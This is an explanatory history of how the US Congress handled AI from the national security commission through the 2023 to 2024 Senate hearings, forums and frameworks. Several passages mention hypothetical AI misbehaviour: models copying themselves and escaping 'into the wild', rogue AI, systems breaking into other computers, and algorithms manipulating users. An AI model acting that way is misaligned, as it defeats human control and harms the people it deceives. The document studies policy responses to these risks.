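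The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had 15 members. Members of Congress nominated 12 of them, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021), a WIRED article. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission. The other members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Its charter provided for a staff of 26 and about $5 million a year.

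In March 2020 the NSCAI said it would issue recommendations every quarter rather than wait for its final report, partly because of that year's timetable for defence legislation and budgets. VentureBeat (2020) reported that a July batch contained 35 recommendations, ranging from an accredited university for AI talent to faster military adoption of AI.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its final report in March 2021. The 756-page report included draft bills for Congress and draft executive orders for the president. Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on it that month, titled *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (House Armed Services Committee, 2021). The commissioners then planned to spend six months helping to carry out the proposals, particularly through the next defence act, according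 to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

By the commission's own count, Congress put 19 of its recommendations into the defence act of December 2020. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, gave the same figure to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). One of the adopted recommendations made the head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defence, and another used an existing exchange programme to bring in staff from technology companies.

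The figure of 19 may be generous, since it comes from a body judging its own success, and it counts a change to a reporting line the same as a large programme. A match between a recommendation and a law also does not prove that Congress would have done nothing without the recommendation. But these were specific administrative changes, and legislators do not usually arrive at such details independently. The textual evidence of influence is therefore much stronger here than for anything Buolamwini or Whittaker proposed.

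### Whose interests the commissioners served

Several commissioners worked for companies that competed for Pentagon contracts, and some of the recommendations would have led the Pentagon to use such companies. For example, the commission recommended an internal platform for AI projects that would use "a pool of vetted cloud companies". Schmidt stayed on the board of Google's parent company until 2019 and invested in Rebellion Defense, a military contractor. His ethics disclosure was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually a dozen pages at most, according to EPIC (2021), which sued to obtain the commission's records.

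The commission also worked largely in private at first. A federal judge ruled in December 2019 that it had to answer requests for its records, and a ruling in June 2020 forced it to meet in public, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reported. Whittaker called the commission an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* found that Schmidt had sought business ties with that industry while warning the public about it.

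Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that most of the 15 members came from outside the technology industry, that lawmakers and agencies had chosen them, and that they had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. Schmidt's spokesperson said that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed his ethics paperwork.

These answers address whether the members broke any rules, but don't settle whether a panel with fewer executives would have given different advice. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, thought the commissioners had leaned heavily towards deploying AI, and noted that they had not proposed a comprehensive privacy law or concrete rights for people harmed by AI. The commissioners did want security agencies to formally assess risks to privacy and civil liberties, and to appoint senior officials for responsible AI. Congress was still considering both ideas when the commission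 closed in October 2021.

### The National AI Initiative Act

Members of the House Science Committee had said at the June 2019 hearing that they were working on a bipartisan bill for a national AI strategy. Johnson and the committee's senior Republican, Frank Lucas, introduced it in March 2020 as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Congress added the bill to the same defence act that contained the commission's 19 recommendations, and passed the act into law over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021.

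The law created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, allowed the National Science Foundation to fund research institutes, and required NIST to write a voluntary framework to help organisations manage AI's risks. Clark had asked the committee for more testing and measurement by agencies such as NIST, but he may not deserve credit for the framework, because Trump had already ordered NIST in February 2019 to plan technical standards for AI. Lucas reminded the committee of that order in a written statement for the hearing at which Clark testified.

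The law also set up the National AI Advisory Committee under the Commerce Department, reviving an idea from the failed FUTURE of AI Act of 2017. The committee had to consider American competitiveness, the displacement of workers and, as a scientific matter, progress towards artificial general intelligence. A subcommittee on law enforcement was to advise the president on bias, including whether police use of facial recognition needed more oversight. This provision for advice on whether to have rules was the main thing that Congress enacted on the subject after all the hearings. The Commerce Department did not name the committee's first members until April 2022. They included Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded another AI company, Anthropic.

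### Why the commission got more into law

Horvitz and Moore had both testified at the Senate's first AI hearing in 2016, but no law followed from what they said. As commissioners, they helped produce at least some of the 19 provisions. They were already prominent in 2016, so fame can't explain the difference.

Staff explain part of the difference. Buolamwini had about five minutes for her opening statement and then answered members' questions. The commissioners had two years and employees to turn their ideas into legal text. The NSCAI's *Staff List* includes two employees who worked only on legislative affairs. The commissioners could also meet the people who would vote. Bajraktari wrote in the NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* that members of Congress and their staff had "worked closely" with the commission. Schmidt's emails, which EPIC obtained, showed that he also had close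 relationships with members.

But the National AI Initiative Act became law on the same day without a commission behind it, so having a commission's staff to draft provisions was not essential. Both measures passed as part of the defence act. Congress has passed a defence act every year for six decades, and a provision that both parties can accept may become law as part of it when it would never get a vote alone. Stefanik proposed both a commission and a jobs report in 2018. The commission was included in the defence act and became law, while the jobs report was a standalone bill and did not pass.

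The content of the requests mattered at least as much. Most of the measures that passed gave agencies money, staff or a topic to study. Buolamwini wanted to stop police from using a tool they already had, and Whittaker wanted to place duties on some of the richest companies in the country. Both requests drew opposition from people with a lot to lose. The commissioners were telling a Congress already worried about China how to compete with it. Schmidt told a hearing in February 2021 that Chinese leadership in key technologies was "a national crisis".

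Even the commission struggled to get its expensive proposals adopted. It had called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Three years later, in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Senate AI Working Group was still urging colleagues to reach that figure "as soon as possible".

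## Spring 2023: two open letters and Sam Altman's first Senate testimony

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a few months, millions of people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation and write a passable speech. ChatGPT's release is the main alternative explanation for any increase in legislators' attention that seems to have resulted from the letters and testimony of spring 2023.

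Legislators themselves often pointed to the technology as the reason for their attention. When Sam Altman testified on 16 May 2023, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said, "A year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing," because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

Four senators at that hearing described how they or their staff had used ChatGPT or similar software. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked for a tweet about long queues at a polling place, and the draft gave voters an invented address. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks. Mazie Hirono's staff had generated a speech in her voice on the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and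 it was good enough that she joked about whether she needed staff. The senators' worries followed closely from these experiments. Klobuchar asked Altman about elections, and Blackburn asked him about paying musicians.

Congress was holding hearings on AI before either letter came out. A Senate Armed Services subcommittee discussed AI in cyberspace operations in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace*, 2022). A House subcommittee discussed AI and defence on 9 March 2023 (House Armed Services Committee, *Defense in a Digital Era*, 2023). Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, led a Senate hearing on AI's risks and opportunities the same month.

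### The pause letter

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute responded with an open letter dated 22 March, and the press reported on it a week later. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Stuart Russell and the Canadian neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

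The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs would agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Other AI research and the use of products already on sale could continue.

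The signatories asked whether people should automate all jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, or let machines spread propaganda. They also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The letter gave legislators many more specific risks and proposals to consider than the 2015 letter had.

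The signatories included Musk, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry. More than 31,000 people eventually joined them. Some critics, quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, objected that imagined apocalypses were taking priority over present harms such as racist and sexist bias.

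Most members of Congress did not respond at first. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* found that even Peters, fresh from his own AI hearing, had issued no statement. The White House pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that it had published the year before. (In Europe, members of the European Parliament published a reply.)

The few members who commented disagreed with each other. On the day the letter became news, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, rejected a pause. Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems* quoted him as saying that it would hold the United States back unless China proved it was pausing too. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican in the House, told Fox News that Musk wanted "to put the brakes on, and I agree with it".

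Rounds brought the letter up again on 19 April, at a Senate Armed Services hearing on AI and defence. The three witnesses were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND and had sat on the National Security Commission on AI, and executives from the software company Palantir and the cybersecurity company Shift5. All three opposed a pause, according to *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense* (Gorrell, 2023). Matheny called a pause "close to impossible" and said it was unclear how anyone would use the time.

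Hawley asked about the letter at the May hearing, describing it as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders to halt all further AI development. Marcus corrected him, saying that some 27,000 people had signed and that they wanted to stop only systems like a future GPT-5. But Marcus said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that instead of a pause he would prefer to stop companies from releasing products to 100 million people without outside review. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He objected that the signatories had not explained what should happen after the six-month pause.

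Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said, "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed, and explained that he had signed the letter calling for a pause "to call attention to how serious the problems were". Blumenthal warned that foreign adversaries would keep going.

He had not changed his mind by July, when he compared AI development to a gold rush. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the subcommittee's six AI hearings and argued that industry witnesses had encouraged senators to see the technology as unstoppable. That may partly explain the resistance to a pause. But Rounds had cited China as his reason within hours of the letter's publication, so he did not need to hear it from an industry witness.

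Six months after its letter, the Future of Life Institute said in a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and noted that Congress had since held hearings on large-scale risks. The letter could have had some influence on the May hearing, which took place nearly seven weeks after the letter became news. Hawley's question shows that at least one senator knew of the letter, and Blumenthal put a memorandum from the institute into the hearing record. But GPT-4 could have prompted both the letter and the hearing, and no senator at the hearing supported a pause.

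### What the three witnesses proposed

Altman had met many legislators before he testified. He had dined with dozens of them the previous evening, and several told CNBC that they were impressed (Fortune, 2023). Blumenthal and Booker mentioned at the hearing that they had already talked to him privately.

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might combine "licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above some threshold of capability. He became more specific when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman's answer had three parts:

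- A new agency would license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take a licence away.
- Developers would have to show that a model could not do certain dangerous things before deploying it. One test would be whether the model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".
- Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

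Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models such a law should cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation used to make a model, though this would need updating as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Under his proposal, small companies and open-source developers would face lighter rules.

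Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one new drugs undergo, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. He also wanted research on making AI more trustworthy, and suggested an international body for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, thought existing regulators should do most of the work. She proposed strict rules for risky uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, rather than for the technology itself.

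Marcus also warned about regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the agency that should restrain them. He said large AI companies could accept rules that did little except keep out smaller rivals. A little earlier, an exchange between Kennedy and Altman had shown how capture might begin. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, and Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend other people.

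### What the senators asked about

Thirteen senators asked questions, including four who did not belong to the subcommittee. The table sorts their main concerns by kind of risk.

| Risk | Senators who pressed it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and false information | Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Hirono, Welch | Campaigns using AI to predict and steer voters' opinions |
| Privacy and children | Hawley, Blackburn, Ossoff, Blumenthal | Training on personal data; products that keep children on screens |
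| Copyright and local news | Blackburn, Klobuchar | Payment for musicians and newspapers |
| Corporate power | Booker, Blumenthal | A few companies controlling the most capable models |
| War and foreign rivals | Graham, Coons | Drones that select their own targets; AI built on Chinese Communist Party values |
| Jobs | Blumenthal, Hawley | Millions of displaced workers; possible cuts of 7,800 posts at IBM |
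| Bias | Padilla, Booker | Poor performance in languages other than English |
| Catastrophe | Kennedy, Hirono | AI that kills everyone; harms from future general AI |

Kennedy was the only senator to raise human extinction as his own concern. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us", deliberately or not. Though the question sounded like a joke, it prompted Altman to propose tests for dangerous capabilities, which he explicitly linked to Kennedy's scenario.

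Near the end of the hearing, Marcus observed that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of their time on current risks and called this appropriate, but he asked the senators to make time for the risks of more capable systems. The law firm Akin Gump (2023) told its clients the same day that senators were concerned about intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs. The announcement from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023), stressed elections and companies' liability.

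The senators also repeatedly brought up social media. Most of them regretted that Congress had failed to regulate it, and several blamed Section 230, a 1996 law that largely protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Blumenthal, Durbin and Coons said Congress must not repeat the mistake with AI. This regret, which did not come from warnings about AI, made the senators receptive to a call for early regulation.

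### "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs"

Blumenthal came close to asking about extinction himself. He quoted Altman as having once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called "my biggest nightmare", and asked Altman what his was.

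Altman answered only the part about jobs. He expected AI to eliminate some jobs entirely and create better ones, and said that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery then talked about retraining. Marcus said that jobs were not really Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman, who never used the word "extinction", said he feared that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

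Blumenthal had called job losses perhaps "the biggest nightmare" in his opening statement, before any witness spoke. In a single question, he seems to have fitted Altman's warning about the survival of humanity into that concern. Schiff similarly found in federal strategy documents that the purpose of a warning can change on its way into policy.

Altman could have corrected Blumenthal immediately but did not, so Marcus did. Altman's reply was still so vague that a senator could have interpreted it in many ways. Yet Blumenthal apparently understood more than his question suggested. Near the end of the hearing, he said that after talking to Altman privately, he agreed that the danger from more capable AI "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". Altman may have been more direct in those private conversations, which left no public record.

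### The extinction statement

Altman gave a clearer answer on 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, when he signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The 22-word statement said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio also signed, as did the heads of two other leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

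The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short because it wanted to show how many experts were concerned about AI's most severe risks. Its introduction explained that people could find it hard to voice that concern. The signatories include Eric Horvitz, who had said in 2015 that he didn't think people would lose control of AI. He may have become more worried by the time he signed, but he could also have thought extinction very unlikely and still agreed that preventing it mattered.

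Since AI had caused no catastrophe, the organisers cited disasters in other fields to make their case. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, pointed out that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and argued for setting up institutions before AI risks took people by surprise.

The signatories did not ask for a pause, an agency or a test. This made the statement hard to reject, but legislators could not turn it into a bill. It also came too late to influence Altman's hearing. One member of Congress, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed it. His signature shows he was willing to endorse the warning publicly, but not that the statement had persuaded him.

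### What became of the licensing proposal

Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the May hearing historic because he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He was reacting as much to who was asking as to what they wanted. A professor proposing the same agency would probably have attracted much less notice.

Matheny had proposed licensing to senators four weeks before Altman, though Altman made the idea far better known. At the April hearing, Matheny said he lay awake worrying about AI-developed cyber weapons and bioweapons, according to RAND's overview of his testimony. Gorrell reported that he repeatedly called for "a licensing regime" based partly on how much computing power a model used, and wanted companies to tell the government when they were training large models. MeriTalk reported that the subcommittee's chairman,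 Joe Manchin of West Virginia, gave the witnesses 30 to 60 days to send ideas for regulation so that lawmakers could start drafting.

Some of Altman's support also came from senators who already wanted regulation. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI systems to nuclear power plants and told the May hearing that Congress should create an agency to grant and withdraw licences. He had already told Fox News in March that AI needed "some guidance and regulatory oversight". Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said "we absolutely have to have an agency". He had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the previous year and planned to reintroduce it.

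The transcript gives better evidence that Altman influenced Hirono. She began by saying she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast, and pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman replied that he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems that might come later, not existing models. "I agree," she said, adding that such systems could do major harm. She then told Montgomery that "based on what I'm hearing today", Congress would probably need to do much more than regulate particular uses. Hirono did not commit to licensing, but she adopted Altman's distinction between existing models and more powerful future systems.

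Hawley resisted the idea of an agency because he thought companies usually captured their regulators. He preferred to let people sue AI developers. Blumenthal, drawing on decades in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked enough money and scientific expertise.

Even so, in September 2023 the two men released a framework that would require AI companies to register with an independent oversight body, according to GZERO Media's *AI comes to Capitol Hill*. This is the strongest sign that the licensing proposal had some effect, because Hawley had publicly doubted that kind of institution four months earlier. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to Altman, since Matheny and Marcus had made similar proposals and the subcommittee had heard more witnesses in July. The framework was an outline for legislation rather than a bill. That Congress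 ended in January 2025 without creating a licensing agency, and later that year Altman told senators he opposed requiring government approval before companies released new models.

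## July 2023 to 2024: Senate hearings, closed forums and who was invited

Thirteen senators questioned Altman in May 2023, but only five came on 25 July to hear more alarming testimony from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Travel may partly explain the lower turnout, since many senators were flying back to Washington that day. The subject was also no longer new. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) counts the July hearing as the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year.

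### Biological weapons and loss of control

Amodei sorted AI's risks by how soon he expected them. He said that bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, and that autonomous systems might threaten humanity in the long term. He spent most of his opening statement on the medium-term risk that people would misuse AI once it became good at science.

Amodei's example was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out how much AI could help someone make one. Some of the steps require knowledge that people can't find through Google or in textbooks, which helps to prevent attacks. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years. Later in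 the hearing he named 2025 or 2026 as the years to worry about.

Nobody had given the subcommittee such a specific forecast before, but senators had no way to check it. Amodei was extrapolating from his own company's tests, and he did not describe the missing steps in public, presumably for security reasons. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That roughly fits his timetable, although it is weaker evidence than a finding that the model could provide such help.

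Bengio talked about losing control of AI. He had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only a few years or decades. He worried most that it could arrive within five years, because governments would need longer to prepare. He estimated that good regulation could make a "rogue AI" about 100 times less likely, but did not explain how he reached that figure. Since some people would ignore any rules, he also wanted research on defending against such a system.

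Russell explained that control might fail if developers specify a system's fixed objective badly and the system pursues it anyway. For example, companies trained social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms did so by manipulating users. Russell thought language models were harder to control because they learn by imitating people, and nobody knows what goals they absorb in the process.

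The senators mostly began with other subjects. Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election, because he thought nothing focused Congress's attention better than an election. Klobuchar asked about telephone scams and fake videos of candidates, and Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' incomes. Hawley asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, then about chip supplies from Taiwan and about Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT, some for as little as $1.46 an hour.

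Even so, the hearing covered catastrophic risks at far greater length than the one in May. Blumenthal asked whether people could develop defences against an AI that might create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply on its own. He also asked about shutting down dangerous systems, and about the risks of publishing models for anyone to download. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* (existential risk) was expected to contain only a handful of quotations, and its compiler was surprised by how many there were.

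But most of this interest came from Senator Blumenthal. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, emphasised large technology companies, supply chains and offshored jobs. Even *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Blumenthal's own office, opened with election security.

It is also unclear how much the witnesses changed Blumenthal's mind. He said in his opening statement that he had already concluded the country needed a new agency, and he listed licences and independent testing among the ideas gaining support in both parties. But he had read the witnesses' written testimony by then and had talked to Amodei, so they may still have influenced him. His constituents may have too. He said people in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control gripped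 them.

### How much of the testimony reached the framework

Blumenthal wanted to use the July hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws". In September he and Hawley announced their framework. The table compares the witnesses' main proposals with the text Blumenthal's office published.

| Proposal at the July hearing | Who supported it | In the September framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | Bengio, Russell | Yes, for models like GPT-4 and for high-risk uses such as facial recognition |
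| Safety tests that a model must pass before release | Amodei | Partly: developers must run a testing programme, but there is no stated pass mark |
| Independent audits | Amodei, Bengio | Partly: the new oversight body could audit companies seeking licences |
| Reports of serious failures | All three, when Blumenthal suggested it | Yes, with a public database |
| A right to know when one is dealing with a machine | Russell | Yes |
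| Keeping AI chips and models from hostile actors | Amodei | Yes, through export controls and sanctions |
| Recall of models that break the rules | Russell, Amodei | No |
| A kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers | Russell | No |
| A ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people | Russell | No |
| Public money for safety research | All three | No |
| Limits on publishing the largest models | Bengio | Only for transfers to hostile or abusive countries |

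The senators mostly kept ideas already in circulation. Matheny and Altman had both proposed licences that spring, and in June the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had told a House committee that the government might need a new agency to license AI software. The framework left out Russell's kill switch and compulsory recall, which were more distinctive and would have been better evidence of influence.

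The framework did keep one of the hearing's phrases, "safety brakes", but with a different emphasis. In July Blumenthal had used the term, which he credited to Microsoft, to mean the ability to shut down a dangerous AI system. The framework's examples are telling people when AI is making decisions and giving them the right to a human review. Those measures would help someone refused a loan by a bank's software, but they would not stop an AI system from copying itself across the internet.

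Other parts of the framework came from the senators' own priorities, such as Hawley's wish to let people sue AI companies. Blumenthal told News 12 that he had personally seen how impersonations and fake photographs could mislead people (*Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public*, 2023). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group focused on catastrophe, still endorsed licensing, liability and controls on the spread of advanced AI in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*.

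Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators did not introduce a bill to test the most advanced models until 2025.

### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums began the week after Blumenthal and Hawley released their framework. He wanted experts to talk to one another while "senators and our staffs and others just listen", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. Schumer ran the forums with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. At the first forum, the four asked the questions and other senators could not speak, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023).

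More than 65 senators attended the forum on 13 September, where the guests included Musk, Altman, Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. When Schumer asked everyone to raise a hand if the government should play a role in regulating AI, everyone did. Some wanted a new agency to do it, while others preferred existing bodies such as NIST. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws.

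Eight more forums followed by 6 December, most of them two or three hours long. Tech Policy Press kept a list of attendees. About 60% of the guests at the first forum were public figures from well-known technology companies, but later sessions were more mixed. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from universities.

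The mix of guests varied widely between sessions, which the totals don't show. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum were union leaders. At the national security forum, most guests came from technology and defence companies, with two civil society groups and one union also attending. Companies were best represented at the first forum, which the most senators attended.

Only two people attended more than one forum: Schmidt and Amanda Ballantyne, who ran the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. At the national security forum, Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in an opening speech of about 450 words, then put the first questions to Schmidt. People who were there said that Schmidt and most of the industry guests called for more government money. Matthew Biggs, the president of an engineers' union, objected to spending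 billions on "something that we're not even sure about".

### Seventeen people on the probability of doom

The eighth forum was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer, the Senate majority leader, gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to state their "p(hope)" and their "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. He asked seriously, whereas Cruz had raised the same danger in 2016 with a joke about Skynet.

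Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, put the probability at 10% or more. The exact number mattered little to him, because he thought even the odds in Russian roulette were unacceptable. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the risk to the unproven idea that physicists could create a black hole with a particle accelerator. Russell would not give a probability, because he thought the outcome depended on what people decided to do.

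Several guests put the risk at zero. Russell told Tech Policy Press that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter, and that he was a little surprised senators had invited them to discuss extreme risks. The pattern would be important if accurate, but there is no transcript to check it against. Other guests were more concerned about discrimination and disinformation, which they thought could grow into larger dangers if ignored.

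In the second hour the guests discussed solutions. According to Russell, nobody claimed to know how to keep AI under control, although many people had said there was no risk.

Only two senators besides the four hosts, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, attended any of Schumer's session devoted to catastrophic risk. The first forum had drawn about two-thirds of the Senate. Part of the decline must be due to fatigue after three months and the absence of Musk and Zuckerberg, since the national security forum later that day drew only five senators besides the hosts.

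### The roadmap: money first

Schumer's group published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. It recommended work for Senate committees but proposed no specific legislation of its own, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

*US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) lists the group's recommendations, which roughly show how much space each subject received. Thirteen entries are about funding, for purposes such as chips, robotics, new materials and modernising government. The group's headline request was the $32 billion a year that Schmidt's commission had proposed.

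The senators wanted legislation on retraining, and they supported a bill to measure how many jobs automation destroyed and created. They also wanted a study of what to do if general-purpose AI displaced workers in the long term. On bias, they thought existing civil rights laws should apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps in those laws. They suggested considering a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour, to set the United States apart from China.

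The senators made one recommendation about artificial general intelligence, which asked committees to define it better, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy. They also suggested research on managing AI's risks, a centre for sharing information about those risks, and a way to decide when a model was dangerous enough to classify as secret. Catastrophic risk had therefore become a subject for official study, but the senators did not propose limits on the companies developing advanced AI.

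IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the roadmap. The Future of Life Institute (2024) praised the senators' "remarkable grasp of the critical questions" but said it was urgent to regulate the riskiest systems.

The $32 billion request is the clearest match between the roadmap and any prominent technologist's proposal, because the senators named the commission as their source. Bengio and Russell were also invited to the forums, but the recommendations contain nothing as specific from either of them.

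### The Romney group, the insiders and the House

In April 2024, a month before the roadmap, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, released a framework with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. It covered only extreme risks, in which AI could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. The four senators wanted the government to oversee large purchases of computing hardware and the development of the most powerful models, and to require a licence to release those models. They left open whether Congress should create a new agency for this or use an existing department.

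Their concern closely resembled Amodei's warning, but national security officials and biosecurity researchers were also giving similar ones. The framework initially covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold President Biden had already used in an executive order. In December Romney's group, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill to set up a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill died when Congress adjourned about two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate.

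Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from former insiders from AI companies on 17 September 2024. Helen Toner had been on the OpenAI board that briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff, Margaret Mitchell had co-led an AI ethics team at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta. They could describe how the companies behaved, as well as what they feared might happen later.

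Saunders testified that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He thought artificial general intelligence could arrive in as little as three years. He also said OpenAI's newest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Toner told senators that many people outside the companies dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing, but people inside took it seriously as a goal. She and Saunders asked for whistleblower protections.

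Mitchell focused on better methods for evaluating models and anticipating how people would use them. Harris called voluntary self-regulation a myth and told the senators that their own year-old framework and their bills already contained many of the solutions.

A bipartisan House task force finished its work in December 2024. Its report had more than 250 pages and 89 recommendations, with separate chapters on subjects including civil rights, education and the workforce, and agriculture, but none on loss of control. Ted Lieu, one of the task force's two chairmen, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but its members preferred to regulate AI gradually, through the agencies that already dealt with each industry.

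### Leach's study of the six hearings

Rachel Leach analysed six Senate hearings to find out whether the technology industry had shaped how senators understood AI. The hearings run from Altman's in May 2023 to the insiders' in September 2024, and contain 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then coded passages of one to six lines to find ideas that recurred across the hearings.

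Leach found three common beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are promoting American values by building it. She argued that industry witnesses introduced these beliefs and senators adopted them, often without the original caveats. For example, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that existing systems could not. Two months later, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

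The belief that AI development is inevitable could explain the senators' resistance to a pause. It could also explain why Blumenthal, in July, seems to have feared that AI may kill people but seen no point in limiting its development.

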